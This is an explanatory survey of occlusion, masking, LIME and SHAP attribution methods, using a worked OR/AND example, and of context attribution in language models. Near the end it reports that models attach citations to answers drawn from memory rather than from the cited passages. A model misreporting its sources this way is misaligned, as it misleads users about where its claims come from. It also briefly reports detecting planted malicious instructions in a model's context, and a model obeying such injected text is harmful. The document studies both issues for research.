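# Feature-based explanations of machine-learning models: occlusion and perturbation methods, their reliability, and confirmation bias

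## What feature-based explanations are and what is said against them

Feature-based explanations show which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output on that input. For image models, they are usually heatmaps laid over the picture. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave a photograph of a cat and a dog to an image classifier, a neural network that returns a score for every category it has learned. The heatmap they computed for the category "tiger cat" coloured the cat but not the dog, and the one for "boxer", the dog's breed, did the reverse.

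Such a heatmap should show which parts of this photograph raised the network's score for "tiger cat", which are not necessarily the parts where the cat is. If the network had recognised the cat by the rug underneath it, a correct heatmap would colour the rug. Selvaraju and colleagues also concede that their map locates the cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, since stripes, ears and eyes all lie inside the coloured area.

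### Features, attributions and maps

A feature is a part of an input to which a method can assign importance, such as a pixel, an image region, a word or a table column. A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for a single output of a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes the model as a function f that turns an input x with d features into a number f(x), such as the score for "tiger cat". The attribution is a vector φ with d entries, where φᵢ is the credit or blame assigned to feature i. Many methods also need a baseline x′, which supplies the values that replace absent features (such as black, grey or a blur), and aim for scores that add up to f(x) − f(x′). A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap, though some papers use the name only for one particular gradient method.

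These explanations are local, meaning that each one explains a single prediction. A global explanation covers a whole category or a whole model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of saliency maps for two different cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. The two maps don't show how much ears matter to the category "cat". To find that out, someone would have to go through many pictures and form a general judgement by hand.

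### Removing a feature and measuring a slope

A perturbation method alters or removes features, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced occlusion, an early form for image networks. A grey square slides across the picture, and each position gets the score f(x) − f(x with the square in place), where f is the model's output for a given class. If the output for "tiger cat" drops sharply when the square covers the cat's face, the face mattered. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, also score features by altering inputs.

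Perturbation methods need only the model's outputs, whereas gradient methods need access to its parameters, as *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) points out. But perturbation methods are slow, because every position of the square requires another run of the network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) mentions running times of up to hours for a single image.

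A gradient method scores each feature by the slope of the output, which is how fast f(x) would change if that feature changed by a vanishingly small amount. These methods are fast because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. Much of the later evidence concerns three of them. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Grad-CAM, the method behind the cat heatmap, takes slopes at the network's last convolutional layer, where each unit responds to a patch of the image. It uses these slopes to weight the layer's activations and combine them into one coarse map. On the cat-and-dog photograph, this map was very similar to an occlusion map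 and took orders of magnitude less computation.

The two families can still give completely different results, because a slope and a contribution are different quantities. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of a person's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second 10,000, so the ranking is reversed. Slopes are useful for deciding what to change, while contributions show what the present result consists of, which Ancona and colleagues think is usually what people want from an explanation.

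In a nonlinear model the gap can be wider. For example, a score might rise with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stay level. At a value of 3 the slope is zero, so a plain gradient method assigns the feature no importance, even though setting the feature to zero would reduce the score to zero. Sarpong and Commey call this gradient saturation.

The quantities are related all the same. Ancona and colleagues write the effect of removing one feature as

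f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ × (average slope as feature i runs from 0 to xᵢ).

Occlusion with a zero baseline depends on the model's slope along the whole path from zero to the feature's actual value, whereas a plain gradient depends only on the slope at the actual value. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly the occlusion score. Integrated Gradients also averages slopes along a path, but it changes all the features together, so it captures joint effects that removing one feature at a time can miss.

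### Faithfulness, plausibility and bias

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. The distinction is still standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats it and adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on differing assumptions.

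A small test by Ancona and colleagues shows that judging explanations by eye can mislead. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and compared two maps for a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while occlusion of single pixels did not. The Integrated Gradients map may look better, because the absence of strokes in the middle is good evidence for a zero. But when they deleted pixels one by one in the order each map ranked them, the occlusion ranking changed the network's output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, and Integrated Gradients changed it faster after that. Inspecting the maps by eye would not have revealed this difference.

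Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. A viewer can find stripes or ears in the coloured area of the heatmap, depending on which they already think the network uses to recognise tiger cats. Ancona and colleagues describe a similar bias among researchers, who judge a method more favourably when its maps match their expectations, even if another method reflects the network more accurately. *HIVE* (2021), a study of how people read visual explanations, uses the term more loosely, for participants who tended to believe a model's predictions, right or wrong, once an explanation accompanied them. That is closer to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, because the belief came from the machine rather than the participant.

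A concept is a property people have a word for, such as "striped", used as the unit of explanation in place of pixels. Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a mapping between two spaces. The first represents the model's state, and its axes are pixel values and internal activations. The second is the space people think in, and its axes are concepts. A user defines a concept by supplying examples of it, sometimes as few as 30 pictures.

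### The charge of 2019

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou of Stanford, with James Wexler and Been Kim of Google Brain, make three claims against feature-based explanations in one paragraph of the introduction to *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019).

The 2019 paper describes these methods as unreliable. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues had found them vulnerable to simple shifts of the input, and Ghorbani and Zou, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier designed small adversarial changes that disrupted the explanations. The paper also cites Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some methods produced similar explanations for a trained network and for a randomised one that had learned nothing.

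They are more concerned that people read these explanations with confirmation bias. They cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which, they say, participants looked at identical explanations and confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions.

Finally, they claim that feature-based explanations do not increase people's understanding of a model or their trust in it. They cite Kim and colleagues again, and an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

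The passage cites six studies for these claims, and five of them list at least one of the passage's four authors. Such overlap is common when a small group starts a line of criticism, and it does not make the findings wrong, but it means that the claims as first stated had little independent support.

Ghorbani and colleagues therefore concluded that explanations should use human concepts. For example, an explanation of how a network recognises a police van might identify the wheel and the police logo as important. Concept methods at the time, such as TCAV by Kim and colleagues, could only test concepts that a person had thought of and illustrated with examples, so in 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues proposed ACE, which extracts candidate concepts from the images automatically.

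Part of the argument for concepts does not depend on the three claims. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) object that importance weights on pixels are at the wrong level of abstraction. This objection would apply even to a perfectly faithful and stable pixel map. Kim and colleagues raised a related objection to LIME, that an explanation that holds only near one input may contradict the explanation of another input from the same category, which reduces the user's trust.

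Later papers repeated this criticism, often in shortened form. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) names confirmation bias as the problem with saliency maps and presents concepts as the way to reach a general audience. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023) uses the phrase in its title. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the field's history as a move from local feature attributions to concepts in search of more global explanations, then discusses the weaknesses of concept-based models.

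### Which methods the charge covers

Ghorbani and colleagues describe feature-based methods as removing or perturbing individual features to approximate each one's importance. For removal, they list zeroing, blurring and shuffling, and cite work by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME. For perturbation, they cite the papers that introduced SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are both gradient methods.

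The broad definition of perturbation methods is defensible. Yeh and colleagues, who again include Been Kim, describe gradient methods as perturbation by infinitesimal amounts, and a gradient does measure the effect of such a change. Kim and colleagues even class TCAV as a perturbation method, because it nudges a network's activations towards a concept. But the broad definition lets evidence about one family of methods count against the other. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, with 50 participants, showed people maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad only, not from occlusion, LIME or SHAP. Its result may well apply to those methods too, since people see a heatmap whichever method produced it, but that still has to be shown. Findings about how a method computes its scores carry over less easily. For example, a gradient that vanishes at one point need not affect a method that covers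 half the picture. Conversely, a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network may respond oddly for that reason alone. A plain gradient does not have this problem, because it never leaves the immediate neighbourhood of the original image.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Unreliability can mean that explanations are unfaithful or that they are unstable, and the evidence has to come from mathematics and from tests on models. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind such tests. If two models that make the same predictions must reach them in the same way, then a method that explains the models differently is unfaithful. If a model works the same way on similar inputs with similar outputs, then an explanation that changes sharply between those inputs is unfaithful; tests with shifted or slightly altered inputs rely on this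 assumption. If some features matter more than others and contribute independently, then deleting the features with the highest scores should change the output, and deleting those with the lowest should not. Each assumption is open to doubt, especially the last, because features in a neural network interact. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that counter-examples are easy to find, because every explanation simplifies and so every method will fail on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

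People cannot judge whether an explanation shows how a model reasoned, because if they knew that, they would not need the explanation. When they rate a heatmap, they rate its plausibility. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the explanations reveal nothing about how it works.

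Testing for confirmation bias requires experiments with people. The experimenter has to know what participants believed beforehand, or give them a belief, and then check whether they interpret the same explanation as support for that belief. Misreading a map is not enough to show confirmation bias, because the map may be unclear or the participants may be guessing.

Claims about understanding and trust also require experiments with people, but with different measurements. Understanding can be measured by whether people can predict what the model will do or tell what it relies on. Trust is harder to score because more trust is an improvement only when the model deserves it. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore aimed for "appropriate trust", and reported that Grad-CAM maps helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks even when both made the same predictions. So at least one published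 result, for a gradient method, pointed against the charge three years before it was made.

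## How occlusion, masking, LIME and SHAP compute importance

Perturbation methods differ in which altered copies of an input they run the model on and how they combine the outputs. One method can therefore give a feature a score of 0 while another gives it 0.5 or 1, even when both scores are computed correctly.

A very small model shows how this happens. Suppose that a network recognises cats only by their ears. Let x₁ stand for the left ear and x₂ for the right, with the value 1 if the ear is visible and 0 if something covers it. The photograph shows both ears, so x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the baseline is 0 for each. One version of the network outputs 1 for "cat" if it finds at least one ear, which is the function x₁ OR x₂. Another version needs both ears, which is x₁ AND x₂. Each network has only four possible inputs:

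| Visible ears | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 |
| left only | 1 | 0 |
| right only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The two networks agree on the photograph and on the fully covered picture. They differ only when a single ear is visible.

### The sliding grey square

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the most probable label at each position, which was "Pomeranian" for most positions but "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible.

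The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so the probability of "Pomeranian" can fall because the evidence for a dog is gone or because the evidence for another class has increased. Anyone using the method therefore has to choose whether to record the probability or the raw class score, before the network converts scores into probabilities.

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded activity inside the network. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Part of an image can therefore strongly activate the network without having much effect on the classifier's output.

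The number of model runs depends on the size of the square and the length of each step. A later comparison of methods used a square of 64 × 64 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time over images of 224 × 224. If the square stays inside the image, one map takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs, one for each position. The user must also choose the fill colour, which can change the scores.

For the two cat networks, a square that covers one ear gives

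OR: f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 = 0,
AND: f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 0 = 1,

and by symmetry the other ear gets the same score. The map for the OR network is blank, although the network uses nothing but the ears. In the AND network each ear gets the full score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 when the output only ever changed by 1. A square large enough to cover both ears gives 1 − 0 = 1 for either network, which removes the blank map but also removes the difference between them.

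### Random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, covers many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image I by a random mask M, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and darkens the pixels where the value is low. They run the model on N masked copies and score each pixel λ by

S(λ) = 1/(N · E[M]) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ),

where ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average mask value. The map is thus a weighted sum of the masks, in which a mask gets a high weight if the model still gave a high output for the class. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which brings many removal methods into one framework, shows that for masks that are strictly on or off the score is simply the model's mean output over all masks that keep the pixel.

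Petsiuk and colleagues draw a mask of only 7 × 7 cells, each on with probability 1/2, then enlarge it with soft edges and shift it by a random number of pixels. They avoid switching single pixels on and off because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks, and small scattered changes can alter a network's output erratically. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, roughly ten to twenty times as many runs as the sliding square needed. They admit that the maps can still be noisy, because 8,000 masks are a small sample. The settings have hardly changed since then, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks of 8 × 8 cells.

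RISE works for any class and any model that returns a number. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a photograph of sheep in which a network had also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They also explained single words in generated image captions by using the captioning model's probability for the next word as f.

If each ear of the cat stays visible with probability 1/2, the masks that keep the left ear are "both" and "left only". Their mean output gives

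OR: (1 + 1)/2 = 1,
AND: (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

RISE therefore ranks the two networks in the opposite order to occlusion. But a RISE score is hard to interpret on its own because it is a mean output, not a difference. Even a tail that neither network uses would get a score equal to the mean over all four rows of the table, which is 0.75 for OR and 0.25 for AND. The ears score 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 higher than the tail in the OR network and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 higher in the AND network. Someone looking at the heatmaps sees only the differences in brightness between regions, which are the same for both networks.

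### Learned masks

Instead of trying masks at random, it is possible to search for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two versions of the search. In the "deletion game" the aim is to delete as little of the image as possible while making the class score drop. With m(u) = 1 for a pixel that stays and 0 for one that goes, they minimise

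λ · Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + f(x₀ altered by m),

where x₀ is the original image and λ sets the price of deleting a pixel. In the "preservation game" the aim is to keep as little as possible while the score stays high.

Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent, starting from a circle in the centre of the image and taking 300 steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method needs access to the network's gradients even though it scores features by removal. They call it model-agnostic because it does not depend on a particular architecture, but unlike RISE, it is not a black-box method.

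Besides choosing λ, the user has to decide what "deleted" means. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and a blur, and used the blur by default. The optimiser will also exploit any oddity of the network that lowers the score, a problem that random masks largely avoid. In one example, the mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and put sharp artefacts into the sky. To discourage such solutions, Fong and Vedaldi learn a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, penalise jagged shapes and shift the image slightly at each step, though these remedies add more settings.

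An advantage of Fong and Vedaldi's mask is that anyone can check it by editing the picture. Another method had highlighted the back bumper in a photograph of a truck. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box chosen using their mask lowered it considerably.

The cat networks show what the search returns. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the mask either delete an ear or keep it, and let each deletion cost λ = 0.1. In the deletion game the totals are:

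- OR: delete nothing, 1; delete one ear, 0.1 + 1 = 1.1; delete both, 0.2 + 0 = 0.2.
- AND: delete nothing, 1; delete one ear, 0.1 + 0 = 0.1; delete both, 0.2 + 0 = 0.2.

The best mask for the OR network correctly deletes both ears. For the AND network, it deletes only one, and the formula does not determine which. The map could therefore show the left ear as important and the right as irrelevant, or the reverse, depending on where the search began. The preservation game keeps both ears for the AND network but has the same problem with the OR network, where it keeps an arbitrary one. The results of both games together distinguish the two networks, but a single map does not show that another mask would be equally good.

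*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes the need to set λ. It fixes the mask's area in advance, finds the mask of that size with the highest output, and then looks for the smallest area that reaches a chosen output level. That area is one ear for the OR network and two ears for the AND network, so the mask's size is informative even where its position is arbitrary.

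### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model, called a surrogate model, that imitates the complex one near the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses the following procedure for an image.

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. Each superpixel is a feature, and z′ is a list of zeros and ones that records which of them are present.
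2. Draw N random lists z′. For each one, grey out the absent superpixels to get a picture z, and run the model to get f(z).
3. Give each picture a weight that falls with its distance D from the original x: π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², using at most K features.
5. Report the coefficients of g as the importance scores.

For text, the features are words, and removing a feature means deleting the word. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism", so the classifier had learned from message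 headers.

With N = 5,000, LIME took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees and about 10 minutes for the Inception image network, on 2016 hardware. The user chooses the superpixels, the grey fill, N, K, the distance measure and the kernel width σ. The scores also vary somewhat from run to run because the masks are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this random sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME.

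Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to x, no linear surrogate will be faithful. They suggest measuring how well g fits the sampled outputs and showing the result to the user.

The cat networks are nonlinear in just this way. Take all four masks, give them equal weight and fit g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂. With such a balanced set of masks, the least-squares coefficient of a feature is the mean output with the feature minus the mean output without it:

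OR: φ₁ = (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5,
AND: φ₁ = (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

The same holds for φ₂. The two networks get identical coefficients and differ only in the intercept φ₀, which is 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND. An importance chart would normally leave the intercept out. Measuring the fit shows that the surrogate misses something, but not what, and it doesn't help to tell the networks apart. For OR, the surrogate predicts 1.25 for the full picture, 0.75 for each single ear and 0.25 for no ears, against true values of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so every prediction is off by 0.25. For AND, every prediction is also off by 0.25, in the opposite direction.

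Distance weights change this result. If D is the ordinary Euclidean distance, then D² is 1 with one ear covered and 2 with both covered, so the four masks have weights 1, a, a and a², where a = exp(−1/σ²). Solving the weighted regression gives

OR: φ₁ = φ₂ = a/(1 + a),
AND: φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/(1 + a).

With a very wide kernel, a is close to 1 and both networks get scores close to 0.5. With a = 0.5, the scores are 0.33 for OR and 0.67 for AND. As the kernel narrows, a approaches 0 and the scores approach 0 for OR and 1 for AND, which are the occlusion scores. The kernel width therefore determines whether LIME measures the effect of removing one feature from an otherwise intact picture or the feature's average contribution when others may be missing too.

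### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The players are now features and the payoff is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the value of feature i as

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

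where F is the set of all features, S runs over every subset that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the subset S. The first is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly those in S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

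The cats have only two orders. In the OR network, the ear that arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the ear that arrives second adds nothing. In the AND network the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each ear comes first in one order and second in the other, so

SHAP computes a feature's importance by averaging how much the output changes when the feature is added, over every order in which the features can be added. Take a model with two inputs, both equal to 1, where a missing input is set to 0. If the model computes OR, the first input's importance is φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.5. If it computes AND, the importance is also φ₁ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.5.

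Lundberg and Lee require the scores to add up to the difference between the output and its base value, a property they call local accuracy. Here the scores add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, whereas the occlusion scores added up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND. But the requirement also makes the ambiguity unavoidable. Both networks' outputs go from 0 to 1, and the ears are interchangeable in both, so any method that gives interchangeable features equal scores and makes the scores add up must give each ear a score of 0.5 in both networks.

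The formula requires the model's output for every subset of features, which takes about a million runs for 20 features and more than 10¹⁵ for 50 superpixels. In practice, the software estimates the values from samples. For each feature, the older estimator puts the features in a random order, runs the model with only those that come before the chosen feature, runs it again with that feature added, and records the difference. It then averages the differences over many orders. With 100 features and 50 orders for each, this takes 100 × 50 × 2 = 10,000 runs.

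Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the scores together. They prove that the Shapley values are the solution to the same kind of weighted regression as LIME's, if a mask that keeps k of M features gets the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M,k) · k · (M − k) ],

where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. For ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014, seventy times less. LIME's kernel gives nearly empty masks the least weight, whereas this one gives them as much weight as nearly full ones. For the empty and the full mask the formula gives an infinite weight, and Sarpong and Commey explain that the software treats these two masks as constraints: the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. For the OR cats this means φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The single-ear masks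 would like φ₁ and φ₂ to be 1 each, and the best compromise is 0.5. For the AND cats they would like 0 each, and the best compromise is again 0.5.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP relies on an easily overlooked choice about how to define f(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given those features. To compute it, they usually assume that the features are independent and replace the missing ones with values from other data. A simpler approximation also treats the model as linear and replaces the missing features with averages. Sarpong and Commey note that sampling more masks does not correct any errors this choice introduces into Kernel SHAP.

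### What the scores leave out

Each method has now given its answer for the same two networks:

| Method | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of one ear | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion of both ears together | 1 | 1 |
| RISE, each ear kept half the time | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| RISE, relative to an unused feature | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Learned mask, deletion game | deletes both | deletes either one |
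| Learned mask, preservation game | keeps either one | keeps both |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, a = 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The missing information is the interaction between the ears. On inputs of 0 and 1, the OR network equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and the AND network equals x₁x₂. An additive list of scores has no entry for the product x₁x₂, so each method includes it in the scores of the individual features. Shapley values split it evenly between the two features, so each feature scores 1 − ½ = ½ for OR and 0 + ½ = ½ for AND. Occlusion assigns the whole product to both features, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0 for OR and 0 + 1 = 1 for AND.

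Readers may wrongly conclude from occlusion's zeros that the OR network ignores the ears. They may also conclude from SHAP's halves that covering one ear would halve either network's output, when it would leave the OR network's output unchanged and reduce the other's to zero. Occlusion is suited to finding out what would happen if one ear were hidden, and Shapley values to dividing the credit for the whole output.

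LIME and SHAP agree here only because there are two features. Suppose the cat has a third feature, its whiskers, and any one of the three is enough. By symmetry, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. LIME with equal weights gives each feature 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, because when a random mask removes the whiskers, at least one ear is still visible in three cases out of four. The LIME scores add up to only 0.75. With ten interchangeable features, LIME would give each less than 0.002, since random masks almost never remove all the others. Text often has interchangeable features because it repeats information.

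### Removing parts of a language model's context

Applied to language models, the same methods usually explain a generated answer by parts of the text that the model had in front of it, such as a set of search results. The simplest is leave-one-out, which is occlusion under another name: delete one passage and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. For a passage cᵢ, a context C, a question X and an answer Y, the score is

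sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X).

It costs one run for every passage, or for every word if the user wants scores for words.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME to this setting. It splits the context into sentences and deletes random subsets of them, with every subset equally likely. For each shortened context, it computes the probability p of the original answer, without generating a new one. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model fits an unbounded number better than a probability, and then fits a linear surrogate with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the scores. ContextCite uses no distance weights, so it corresponds to the equal-weight row for LIME in the table.

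The lasso reduces the number of model runs the method needs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences matter to any one statement, and a regression that favors few non-zero coefficients needs less data in that situation. In their example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Two sentences were responsible for the answer, and removing both had about the same effect as the two single removals added together, so a linear surrogate could represent their joint effect well.

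The ContextCite paper tested its scores on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, by deleting the top-ranked sentences and measuring how much the answer's log-probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. When malicious instructions were planted in the context, ContextCite ranked them first in more than 95% of cases. A single strong cause with no substitute, as in this task, is the easiest case for any removal method.

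Most of the later work tries to reduce the cost further:

- *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out. One of its shortcuts is to let a smaller model discard most of the passages, so that the large model has to score only the rest.
- Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each new subset in the light of the earlier results instead of drawing them all blindly, and report up to 30% fewer runs.
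- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one surrogate on many examples. The training is expensive, but explaining a new answer is then cheap.
- *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among search results. A language model breaks the answer into key points and judges how well each source supports each point, and the Shapley values follow from these judgements by calculation. On one benchmark, Kernel SHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens for comparable agreement with the reference answers.

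*MaxShapley* reduces computation but also changes what is measured. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim but does not support it. Deleting sources identifies the ones that caused a statement, whereas a judge that compares sources with the finished answer identifies the ones that support it.

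The amount of computation matters more as contexts grow. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces statements back through long conversations with AI agents, where an answer may rest on an earlier message that itself rests on a tool's output. In that setting, each call to ContextCite takes 64 runs over the whole conversation, while methods that read attention weights take one. Both ContextCite and the attention-based methods gave better results when they followed the chain step by step than when they made a single attribution over the whole conversation.

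Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate leave-one-out scores with a Taylor series. They let each word fade out gradually and expand the model's output around the full prompt. One backward pass gives all the first-order terms, which are slopes. The higher-order terms describe how those slopes change as words fade. The algorithm estimates these terms with random projections and computes the score exactly for the few words where the estimate would be poor. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, reaching an error of about ε takes on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε model evaluations, however long the prompt is. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better. But the method needs access to the model's internals, each evaluation must also compute higher derivatives, and their experiments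 used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, it also produces a blank map for the OR network.

Both cat networks have counterparts in text. *TracLLM* (2025) gives an example of AND in which one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, another states that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. If the model relies only on the context, deleting either passage removes the basis for the conclusion. Leave-one-out therefore gives each passage full credit, while a Shapley value gives each passage half.

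An OR relationship occurs when a document repeats a fact, since either copy can be enough to answer a question. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied benchmark questions about long documents, such as financial reports, in which one place is marked as the source of the answer. For about a fifth of the questions in their main sample, another place stated the same fact. When they masked only the marked place in questions whose input contained such a copy, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they masked every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. Leave-one-out would have correctly shown that the marked place was unnecessary in most of these cases, but it would be wrong to conclude that the answer did not depend on the document.

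ContextCite's scores on the same material roughly matched the arithmetic. When the marked passage had a copy, it got about a third of the score of a unique passage, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together scored about as much as one unique passage. Someone who reads only the top few entries of the ranking would miss the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, chosen because they contained copies. Yuan and colleagues add that no combination of masks can show which of two copies the model used.

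A model may also have a second copy of a fact in its memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that if a model answers from what it learned in training, ContextCite will not attribute the answer to any part of the context. But low scores don't establish that the model answered from memory, because scores are also low when the model reads the passage but could have answered without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to separate the two sources. It counts a passage as used if the passage has at least an average share of the positive scores. If no passage has a positive score, it counts all of them as covered by the model's own knowledge. However, two passages that state the same fact can each score zero, and this rule would then attribute the answer to memory even if the model had not seen the fact before.

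In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how well deletion separates answers that come from the context from answers that come from the model's memory. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. An answer with the false date came from the passages, and one with the original date came from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory. Except at the two smallest sizes, models attached citations to these answers almost as often as to the others. The rates depend on the replacement. For one model, moving the date by a few years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving it by more than a century gave 16.3%.

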